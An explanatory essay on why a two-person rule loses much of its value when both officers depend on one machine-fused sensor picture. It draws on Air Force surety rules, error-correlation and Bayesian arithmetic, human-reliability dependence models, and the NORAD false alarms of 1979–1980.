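# Two-person rules when both officers rely on the same AI-produced information

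## What a two-person rule checks, and what it takes for granted

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part in a dangerous act, each able to detect and stop a wrong one. Nuclear forces are its best-known users. For example, two officers may read the same screen and both have to agree before a weapon system can go to its next stage of readiness. If one of them misreads the screen, or wants to do something the screen gives no reason to do, the other can object. If the screen itself is wrong, both officers may well be wrong together, and the second officer's agreement adds very little to the first's. This weakness is older than artificial intelligence, but it matters more as software takes over sorting and merging sensor reports, because a larger part of what either officer knows then comes from one machine.

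### The wording of the rule

The U.S. Air Force calls its two-person rule the Two-Person Concept. According to its instruction *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (AFI 91-104, 2013), the rule is meant to stop a lone individual from committing an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on any nuclear weapon, weapon system or certified critical component. Units must identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people have to be present during any task. Each member of the team must be certified as personally reliable, know the task's safety and security requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed the training and have the task as an assigned duty. Anyone who sees a wrong act must immediately try to stop it.

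The rule is designed to control physical access to weapons. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if he does neither. But a member of a team of three or more may go out of sight in a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is.

Later texts are similar. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which replaced the 2013 instruction and was amended in 2022, gives the concept a slightly more modest purpose, which is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do wrong. The conditions for team members barely changed. For land-based missiles, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require at least two authorised persons who can detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures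 during any operation with a nuclear weapon. A Department of Defense manual of December 1996 has almost the same sentence.

None of these provisions requires the two people to have separate information. Two officers who learned everything they know about a situation from one display would satisfy every condition if they were certified and trained and knew the procedure. This is probably not an oversight. Most of the work under the rule is handling, guarding and maintaining weapons, where both people can see the evidence directly, such as a seal, a switch or a line in a checklist. The second person needs to watch and know the correct action to catch a wrong one.

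An error in the checklist would mislead both officers, and the U.S. Air Force addresses that risk separately, by certifying procedures before crews use them. When its safety centre asks for an independent evaluation of a weapon system or item, the evaluating organisation must have no direct responsibility for designing, producing, maintaining or operating it. The service therefore requires independence of those who review equipment, but not of the pair who operate it.

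The same instruction also divides information between people. Under "split-knowledge", no individual or team may know everything that a critical component contains. In one maintenance arrangement at a launch centre, two locks secure a door and nobody may know both combinations. This is meant to keep any one person from knowing enough to do harm. The two-person provisions do not, however, give the second person a separate way to find out whether the act is right.

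### Two wills and two grounds

The phrase "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" covers both deliberate wrongdoing and mistakes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) addresses deliberate arming or launching without proper orders in one standard and inadvertent arming or launching in another.

The rule needs two people who decide separately if it is to stop a deliberate wrongdoer. Suppose an officer decides to launch a missile for reasons of his own. His colleague only has to notice that no order has come, and refuse. The hardware can make that refusal effective. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes American silos where the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. Sharing a screen does little harm in this case. Having the same orders in front of both officers probably helps, because it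 makes a departure from them easier to spot.

Honest mistakes are harder to catch because the person who makes one hides nothing and believes he is right. His colleague can catch the mistake only if he has some reason to believe otherwise, so the two need separate grounds for judgment. *Independent grounds* are evidence or knowledge that did not pass through the source being checked. For example, an officer who hears from a radar station that its scopes are empty has independent grounds for doubting a satellite alarm. He would not gain independent grounds by looking at the same alarm on the same display as his colleague, however carefully he looked.

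Without independent grounds, the pair is vulnerable to *common-mode failure*, in which one shared cause makes several safeguards fail at once. For example, one corrupted data feed can lead two careful officers at separate consoles to confirm the same non-existent missile, even though both followed the rules.

A second officer who relies on the same display can still catch a misread digit, a skipped step or a hand on the wrong switch, because these errors arise after the information reaches the display and he can read the display for himself. Reading the display does not help him catch errors that arose earlier. The value of the second check therefore depends on how often the display is wrong compared with how often the officers make mistakes, and it can be calculated from those probabilities.

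The first purpose is also vulnerable to some extent. A wrongdoer who could falsify the display might obtain the honest consent of both officers and so need no accomplice. The Department of Defense has this kind of route in mind. The 2024 version of its standards refers to preventing unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means", a phrase absent from the list in the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). But falsifying the display takes a skilled attack on a protected system, whereas an accidental fault in a shared display defeats the second purpose without any attacker.

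### Checking an order and judging a warning

Launch crews work near the end of a long chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American architecture for nuclear command, control and communications has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Pentagon is now replacing many elements of this architecture. The *Defense Primer* lists its functions in order: collecting information on threats, passing it to the President, advising him on responses, and sending his choice to the forces.

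The early steps in this chain address whether an attack is real. Satellites more than 22,000 miles up scan for the heat of missile launches and alert NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, as *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* explains. A U.S. Air Force mission directive makes a space warning squadron responsible for ensuring that staff analyse and validate the data and pass them on for attack assessment. If the warning systems detect an attack or an anomaly, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

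Once he has done so, the remaining checks concern the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, described one of them to Congress in 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, he wrote that he would take part in a "decision conference" to authenticate the President's order and ensure that the President was "fully informed" about its implications. The conference leaves some room for a last discussion of whether the order is wise, but the launch crew has no opportunity for one.

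Two certified officers are on duty together in each launch control centre, and U.S. Air Force rules for the missile force require both to authenticate an execution order before they begin to enable or launch missiles. The authenticators they use stay in a sealed container until needed. Commanders may deviate from many safety rules in an emergency, but never from the rule that nobody may use a weapon without a valid and properly authenticated order. Normally, at least two launch centres must also be able to monitor each missile in the squadron and block its launch. If a launch command comes from only one centre, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives crews in the others time to notice and stop it.

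The Air Force allows one of the two officers to sleep on duty, but both must be awake if, among other things, the authenticator container is unlocked with the authenticators inside. This provision shows that the pair is there to guard against a lone wrongdoer, who can do little while the materials stay locked away. Letting one officer sleep would be strange if the Air Force had put two people there to weigh evidence about an attack.

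All these checks test whether the order came from someone entitled to give it. The crew can judge this well because the authenticators were in the container before the message arrived, which makes them independent evidence of who sent it. Having both officers compare the same message with the same authenticators therefore weakens the check only slightly.

Whether missiles are really on their way is a different sort of question, because it concerns events thousands of miles away and the answer can be more or less certain. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* quotes the definition of strategic warning used by U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command in charge of American nuclear forces: "A notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent." The word "may" makes uncertainty part of the definition, and nobody can check such a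 notification against a code in a sealed container.

A launch that the President ordered because of a false warning could therefore pass every check at the launch centre. The order would be authentic, and two reliable officers would carry it out correctly. The surety standards would not forbid the launch either, because the standard on deliberate launches exempts emergency war orders. *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a chapter of U.S. Air Force nuclear doctrine, describes the two-person concept as a technique "to ensure compliance with established procedures", which the crew would have followed.

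Keeping the two questions apart makes sense given the "usability paradox" described in the same doctrine: an enemy must believe that the weapons can be used quickly, yet no individual act or mechanical fault may set them off. A crew that reopened the question of the attack every time an order came would make the weapons less usable, and would have worse information than the people who had already decided. But this separation means that only those who judge the warning are responsible for detecting a false alarm.

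### Several sensors and one picture

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose at that earlier stage. The people there are protected mainly by the variety of their sources. The principal safeguard is *dual phenomenology*, confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects. For instance, infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then detect objects in flight. According to the Nautilus Institute, STRATCOM uses this method to set the threat level of a possible missile event.

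Two sensors of the same kind do not give the same protection as two of different kinds. STRATCOM also relies on "stereo" infrared coverage, in which satellites view a launch from different positions. A second satellite can expose a fault in the first, but something that merely resembles a rocket's heat may look the same from both positions. Only a sensor that works on another principle would then give a different reading. Neither safeguard is a two-person rule, and the Nautilus Institute warns that the "two-action" reporting procedure in the same STRATCOM instruction is something else.

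Sensor variety helps the officers only if it reaches them. Commanders who have minutes to decide cannot read dozens of separate feeds, so they want a *fused picture*, one display or summary that a machine builds from many sensors and reports. For example, a map might show a satellite detection, a radar track and an intelligence report together as one missile symbol. As early as 2015, Hensley, Caviness and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* that defending the American homeland requires four commands, including NORAD, to be able to "fuse" indications and warnings.

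A fused picture can be better than any of its sources, because the software can check a doubtful report against others. But unless the display shows which sensor reported what, an officer cannot tell whether a symbol comes from one source or three. Every report also passes through the same merging software, and a fault there can show a false missile to every officer while the satellites and radars are all working properly. In that case the officers lose the protection of dual phenomenology, even though the sensors still provide it.

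Suppose two staff officers must both approve a target that a machine has proposed. The missile crew's rule leaves it to others to decide what is true, but these officers must decide that themselves. If they both read only the machine's summary, they can confirm that the proposal is complete and the form is in order, but they cannot tell whether the building on the screen is what the summary says it is.

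Access to other sources would help the officers, but only if they used it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence, as when an officer with a telephone line to the radar station doesn't call because the display already reads "confirmed". It can lead to a *commission error*, in which someone follows a machine's wrong instruction despite available information that contradicts it, or an *omission error*, in which someone misses an event because the machine did not report it. Two officers at the same display may both make the same error. An omission error is perhaps harder for the second officer to catch, because the screen shows nothing for them to disagree about.

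## How shared information changes the odds that both officers are wrong

A second officer helps most when the two officers make mistakes on different occasions. Suppose each officer has the same probability, p, of confirming an attack when none is under way. If their errors are independent, one officer's mistake doesn't change the probability that the other is mistaken, and the probability that both err is p × p, or p². Two officers who are each wrong once in 100 occasions would both be wrong once in 10,000.

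Two people who share training, a room and a screen seldom meet that condition. *Error correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the degree to which two people are wrong on the same occasions. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. To find the joint error rate, write down a 1 each time an officer is wrong and a 0 each time he is right. The average of his record is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The covariance of the two records is the probability that both officers are wrong, minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so:

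P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each officer is wrong 1% of the time (p) and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.1, both are wrong 0.11% of the time, which is 11 times the rate for independent errors. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong 0.5% of the time, about half the rate of a single officer. Independent errors would coincide only 0.01% of the time (p²), so a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to double that rate.

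### Two readers of one picture

The formula does not explain why errors coincide. In the case of two officers at one display, a simple model can. Suppose the fused picture is wrong with probability q. When it is wrong, each officer accepts the error with probability a. When it is right, each officer makes a mistake of his own with probability b. Suppose also that the officers judge separately once they have seen the picture, so neither copies the other. Then:

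P(one officer wrong) = qa + (1 − q)b

P(both wrong) = qa² + (1 − q)b²

With illustrative values of q = 0.01, a = 0.7 and b = 0.001, a single officer errs 0.8% of the time, and most of those errors come from the faulty picture. Both officers err together 0.49% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 0.8% squared, or 0.0064%. The second officer therefore cuts the error rate by a factor of 1.6, rather than the 125 expected under independence.

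The officers in this example never influence each other, so their error correlation of 0.61 comes entirely from the shared picture. The covariance is q(1 − q)(a − b)², which is zero only if the picture is never wrong, the picture is always wrong, or the officers err equally often with a good picture and a bad one.

More careful reading would hardly help this pair. Halving b through training would leave the joint error rate at 0.49%, while halving q through better engineering would lower it to about 0.25%. Halving a would lower it to 0.12%, because a is squared in the formula. But an officer who has only the picture can lower a only if the fault leaves some trace in it, such as a missile track that turns in a way no missile could. If the fault leaves no trace, a is close to 1 and both officers are wrong about as often as the picture is, and adding more officers at the same display would not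 change that.

The assumption that neither officer copies the other favors the two-person rule. In a primed check, the second officer already knows his colleague's answer and may be more inclined to agree. If he accepted a false picture 90% of the time after hearing his colleague accept it, both would err about 0.63% of the time, and the second check would cut errors by a factor of less than 1.3. Experiments are needed to determine how real pairs behave.

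### How much agreement proves

Agreement between the officers can also mislead anyone who hears of it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. Suppose the odds of an attack were one in a million before the alarm, and the picture on the screen is 10,000 times more probable if missiles are in flight than if they are not. The odds rise to one in 100, so the chance of an attack is about 1%.

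Two officers now look at the picture and both say "attack". A commander who treats their statements as two separate pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of 10,000, multiplies the original odds by 100 million and gets 100 to one in favour of an attack, or a 99% chance. The correct figure is still 1%, because an officer who knows only the picture would be just as likely to say "attack" in front of it whether or not missiles were in flight. Once the commander has taken the picture into account, the officers' agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

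Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version of this result. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that every juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' votes are independent. They object that jurors normally see the same evidence. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and watches the first ten jurors vote to acquit would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The votes are therefore independent only given the evidence, not given the truth alone.

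Dietrich and List then imagine an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but always interprets the evidence in the best possible way. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching that interpretation. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match it, but the ideal observer can be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. In earlier models, opinion leaders or schools of thought made votes dependent, which usually only slowed the approach to certainty, whereas shared evidence prevents the majority from reaching it. If a court convicts only when the chance of guilt exceeds 95%, and the evidence cannot support that figure, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not justify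 a conviction.

The same ceiling applies to the officers, but their agreement can still be useful to a commander who cannot see the screen and hears their reports by telephone. Suppose the picture always shows an attack when there is one, and falsely shows one in 1 of every 10,000 cases when there is not. Each officer reads the screen correctly 99% of the time. By Dietrich and List's method, one officer's report of an attack multiplies the commander's odds by 98, because a misreading is still the most likely explanation. Two matching reports multiply the odds by 4,950, because the second makes a misreading much less likely, and three multiply them by about 9,900. But the multiplier never exceeds 10,000, so with the same starting odds no number of officers at that screen could raise the chance of an attack above 1%.

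A figure of 99% would be right if the second officer had independent evidence of equal strength, such as a radar detection that was also 10,000 times more probable in a real attack than in its absence. If nothing that could fool the satellite could also fool the radar, the commander ought to multiply the two factors. This is the reason for dual phenomenology. An officer repeating the satellite warning might sound the same on the telephone as one reporting a radar detection, so the commander has to ask each officer how he knows.

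### Double counting inside the machine

Software can count the same measurement twice before any officer sees the result. In a sensor network, stations exchange estimates of an object's position and merge them into one track. Suppose a radar station sends its estimate to a second station, which merges it with its own data and sends the result back. If the radar station treats this result as new information, it counts its own measurement twice.

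The effect on the stated accuracy is easy to calculate. When two estimates are independent, engineers add the inverses of their variances:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates and P is the variance of the merged one. A radar fix with a typical error of 10 km has a variance of 100 km². If the software merges the fix with a copy of itself, the formula gives a variance of 50 km², or a typical error of about 7 km. Merging four copies reduces the stated error to 5 km. The station has measured nothing new, so the real error is still 10 km, but an officer at the display sees what looks like a precise track confirmed by several stations.

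Engineers can prevent this by recording which data went into each estimate and removing the common part before merging. That takes storage and communication capacity, and in a network with loops it may be impossible to separate the common part from the rest. In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann described an alternative called *covariance intersection*, which merges estimates without anyone knowing how they are correlated. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

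1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes the merged uncertainty as small as possible. For two copies of the radar fix, the variance stays at 100 whatever the weight, so merging them no longer makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

Covariance intersection can still benefit from estimates that are good in different respects. Suppose one station locates an object precisely from east to west (variance 1) but poorly from north to south (variance 100), and the other does the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of about 2 in each direction. Treating the stations as independent would give about 1, so if they really are independent, covariance intersection is too cautious and gives about twice the necessary variance.

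In return, covariance intersection guarantees that the uncertainty it computes is never smaller than the actual uncertainty, whatever the unknown correlation. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls an estimator with this property "conservative". Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a better method may exist. The guarantee assumes that each station does not understate its own uncertainty. If a station reports a missile that does not exist and gives it a small error, covariance intersection passes the false report on.

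The same weighting works for the two officers. A commander who doesn't know how much their sources overlap can take the square root of each factor of 10,000 before multiplying. The product is 10,000, and the chance of an attack stays at 1%. If their sources turn out to have been separate, he will have ignored some genuine confirmation.

### How nuclear-plant analysts treat a second checker

Engineers who estimate the risk of human error in nuclear plants have long had to decide how much credit to give a second checker. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the American nuclear regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009) trace the first such analysis to Sandia National Laboratories, which studied human error in aircraft weapon systems in the 1950s and later in making and handling nuclear weapons. By 1967 analysts had a technique that accounted for dependence between operators.

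The best-known formulas come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. In their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst first estimates k, the probability that the second action would fail if it were independent of the first. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, based partly on how closely the two tasks are related and how close they are in space and time. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second action fails given that the first has failed.

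The table gives the results for a task and a check that each have an error rate of 0.01.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Checker errs, given a first error | Both err | Errors cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 0.06% | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 0.15% | 6.6 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 0.505% | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1 |

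Even "low" dependence removes most of the benefit of independence. A better checker does not restore it, because lowering k has little effect on the result once k is small. With high dependence, even a perfect checker (k = 0) would still miss half of his colleague's errors. The two officers in the earlier example fall between high and complete dependence, since one errs 61% of the time when the other has erred.

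Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite the five formulas as a weighted average of k and 1, in which the weight on 1 is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100%. If both people have the same error rate, this weight equals the error correlation ρ. An analyst who chooses "moderate dependence" therefore assumes an error correlation of one seventh.

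The weights are much less certain than the arithmetic. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended that analysts revise them when data became available, but the field has used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate them from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the weights range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. A pair with no joint failures would have had a weight of zero. The study covered successive actions in one operation, not one person checking another.

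The study's estimated weight was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different windows of the control interface. This would be expected if a shared display makes errors more likely to occur together, but there are too few data to be sure. When the type of mental activity changed between the two actions, the estimated weight was about 28 points higher. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be two stages of a single task, such as a diagnosis followed by the action it calls for.

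Herberger and Boring, human reliability specialists at Idaho National Laboratory, point out that dependence can also be negative, as when an operator sees a colleague slip and becomes more alert. THERP's levels leave this out, since they run only from zero to complete dependence. For rare errors the omission has little effect on the joint rate, which can fall only from p², its value under independence, to zero. In 2021 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a model that replaces the general levels with an analysis of causes, examining how a first failure changes the circumstances in which the next person has to act. When two officers rely on the same false picture, an analyst using this model would start with the display.

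### Sagan's case against adding people

In the cases so far, the worst a second officer could do was add nothing, but the political scientist Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra people can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and Sagan gives three reasons why this might backfire. Every added guard is another person who might be working for the attackers, which is a kind of common-mode failure. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

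Shirking is the most relevant of the three to an honest pair of officers. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal, describes how Sagan modelled it. In his model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection.

With Sagan's numbers, however, a second guard still helps if the two fail independently. Two guards who are each 60% effective stop 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for one guard alone and 94% for two who do not shirk. Each guard's effectiveness would have to fall to 50%, a loss of a third, before the pair was no better than one guard. If the two also tend to fail on the same occasions, as officers who share one display do, a smaller loss of vigilance would make the pair worse than a single person.

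Bunn agrees with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance, but he shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of shirking. If each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, rather than by 15 percentage points, total protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to almost 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size. Bunn also thinks that adding guards can improve individual performance. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks, which protects it against the traitor Sagan worries about.

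Neither man had data on how strong these effects are. Bunn proposes collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage, though he concedes that shirking is probably rarer in a drill than on an ordinary night, because the guards know when the test will take place. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three hypotheses into a computer simulation. With common-mode error, adding guards made the simulated system less secure. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the common-mode problem, while overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, it cannot show that real guards behave that way, but it supports the idea that shirking is most dangerous when combined with a shared cause of failure.

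### The price of requiring agreement

A rule that two officers must agree before they confirm an attack makes every confirmation harder, including the correct ones. Let f be the probability that one officer confirms a false alarm and m the probability that he misses a real attack. The pair confirms a false alarm only if both officers are wrong, but it misses a real attack if either of them is. With error correlation ρ, the two rates are:

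P(false alarm confirmed) = f² + ρf(1 − f)

P(real attack missed) = m + (1 − ρ)m(1 − m)

The table uses f = 1% and m = 5%, again only as an illustration.

| Who must confirm | False alarms confirmed | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 5% |
| Two officers, ρ = 0 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two officers, ρ = 0.6 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Two officers, ρ = 1 | 1% | 5% |

Independent grounds give the best protection against false alarms, but they also cause the most missed attacks. The pair's false-alarm rate is lower than a single officer's by (1 − ρ)f(1 − f), and its miss rate is higher by (1 − ρ)m(1 − m). Both differences shrink as the correlation ρ rises. In practice, the correlation may differ for the two kinds of error. For example, a machine might often report missiles that do not exist but rarely overlook real ones.

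Whether a two-person rule is worth the added risk of missing a real attack depends partly on how rare attacks are. Suppose a real attack occurs on one occasion in a million. Over a million occasions, two officers with independent grounds would confirm about 100 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 for a single officer. But the chance of missing the one real attack would rise by about five percentage points. On these numbers, the rule would be a mistake only if missing an attack were about 200,000 times worse than confirming a false alarm, and a false confirmation could itself start a nuclear war.

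With a third independent source, a two-person rule need not increase missed attacks. If confirmation requires any two of three officers to agree, and all three have independent grounds, they would confirm 0.03% of false alarms and miss 0.7% of real attacks, both lower than the rates for a single officer. Three officers at one display whose errors always coincide would get no benefit from the same voting rule.

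The usability paradox in U.S. Air Force doctrine reflects the same tension between the two kinds of error, but the tension is sharper for some forces than for others. A force that can absorb an attack and still retaliate has less to lose from a missed warning, so it can more easily insist on independent confirmation. A force that expects to lose its missiles on the ground risks much more by waiting for confirmation, so its commanders have a stronger reason to accept the first information they receive.

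## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, computers at NORAD repeatedly sent out false warnings of Soviet attacks. American bomber crews had to run to their aircraft before anyone knew whether a warning was real, because a missile from a submarine off the coast could reach their bases within minutes. The command posts saw one large, realistic attack in November, and different numbers of missiles, which kept changing, in June. Both times the officers on duty rejected the warning mainly because satellites and radars, whose data reached them by a separate route, showed no missiles.

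### Two routes from the sensors to the officers

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes four command posts where officers evaluated warnings. NORAD had one in Colorado, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, had one in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

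The infrared satellites and PAVE PAWS, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also analysed the data on submarine-launched missiles and sent its results to the other three. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon therefore had two displays of the same event, one computed from the direct sensor data and one from NORAD's results.

All other sensors reported to NORAD alone, including the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the radars that would be first to pick up Soviet land-based missiles. How much an officer outside Colorado could check therefore depended on the kind of attack. If NORAD's display showed submarine-launched missiles, he could look for them in both infrared and radar data that reached him directly, which gave him dual phenomenology that did not depend on NORAD. If it showed land-based missiles, he could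 still look for the heat of the launches in direct data, but any confirmation from BMEWS would have come through NORAD's computers.

The four posts all used the same satellites, however, so the direct data gave them no protection against an error in a satellite itself.

Officers also knew the order in which the sensors should detect an attack. The satellites should detect every launch shortly after it happened. PAVE PAWS should pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and BMEWS should pick up land-based missiles several minutes later. Land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive. An officer could therefore suspect a warning that did not follow this sequence, even without knowing what had gone wrong.

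### Three levels of conference

When one of the four posts had signs of a threat, or only ambiguous data, all four held a formal conference. These conferences had three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted how many were held at each level.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
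| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 | 0 |

The satellites' sensitivity caused most of this activity. The satellites compare the heat they detect with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and other events in the atmosphere or on the ground can look similar. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a launch. Of the 3,850 missile display conferences in those 18 months, about one in 26 dealt with a possible threat, and none of these turned out to be an attack.

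Duty officers thus had good reason to expect the next warning to be false too. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that they quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because the tracks pointed in harmless directions. Brown added in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that a few lasted long enough for SAC to take precautions such as alerting crews. Such experience keeps people calm but can also make them careless. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that the "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him.

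NORAD's commander decided whether the available data showed a threat, and expressed his judgment as an "assessed confidence" that an attack was under way. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that the system had produced seven false alarms since BMEWS began operating in 1960, and that NORAD's assessed confidence was "no" every time.

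Two of the four threat assessment conferences arose from real objects that sensors had detected. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon brought William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, into the call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three radars had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

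In March 1980 Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The "fan" of possible landing points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the President's airborne command post had begun to roll. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to consider it prudent.

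In these two cases the officers had to identify a real object, but in the other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, there was no object. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that faults in computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. They gave that figure from memory, because nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980.

### 9 November 1979: a realistic attack on every screen

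On 9 November 1979, simulated data describing a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live missile warning computers. The warning system automatically passed the data on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. It appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time as at NORAD, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. In another posting, the Archive puts the number of missiles on the warning screens at 1,400.

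In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Brown wrote for Carter later that month. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alerting and verification procedures for a mass raid. In the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds of the first alert, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had found anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced. They found these anomalies through what Brown called "direct paths" from the sensors to the users.

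NORAD also began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. Its screen showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working, detected none. The satellites and their transmission systems were also working normally and showed nothing to match the launches on the screen. The conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

Brown's point that the sensors were working is important because a dead satellite feed would also show no missiles. When a working sensor detects nothing, that is evidence against an attack, and the evidence is stronger the less likely the sensor is to miss an attack of the size on the screen. Suppose the false picture had raised the odds of an attack from one in a million to one in 100, as in the earlier example. If the satellites had one chance in 1,000 of missing a raid that large, and the radars independently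 had the same chance, the absence of detections from both would divide the odds by a million, to one in 100 million. These chances are invented, and the absence of detections would have been much weaker evidence if the display had shown only one or two missiles.

Looking harder at NORAD's display would have helped far less. Someone had written the scenario to resemble an attack, so it had the internal consistency an officer would look for. An officer at SAC would also have learned little by asking a colleague in the Pentagon what NORAD's display showed there, because the two displays would have matched exactly.

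The checks were fast, but NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post had left Andrews Air Force Base without the President or the Secretary of Defense. Brown conceded that the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft needed review.

### Where the accounts of 1979 differ

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, first reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also says that a technician inserted the tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this version a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation inexplicably passed into the live display.

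Official documents support the test version. Brown wrote of a "test attack scenario", and the later government reports also refer to test or simulated data. But nobody established how the data reached the live displays. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Better training might have been enough to stop someone loading the wrong tape, but an unexplained path between test software and live displays meant that tests needed to be run on separate machines.

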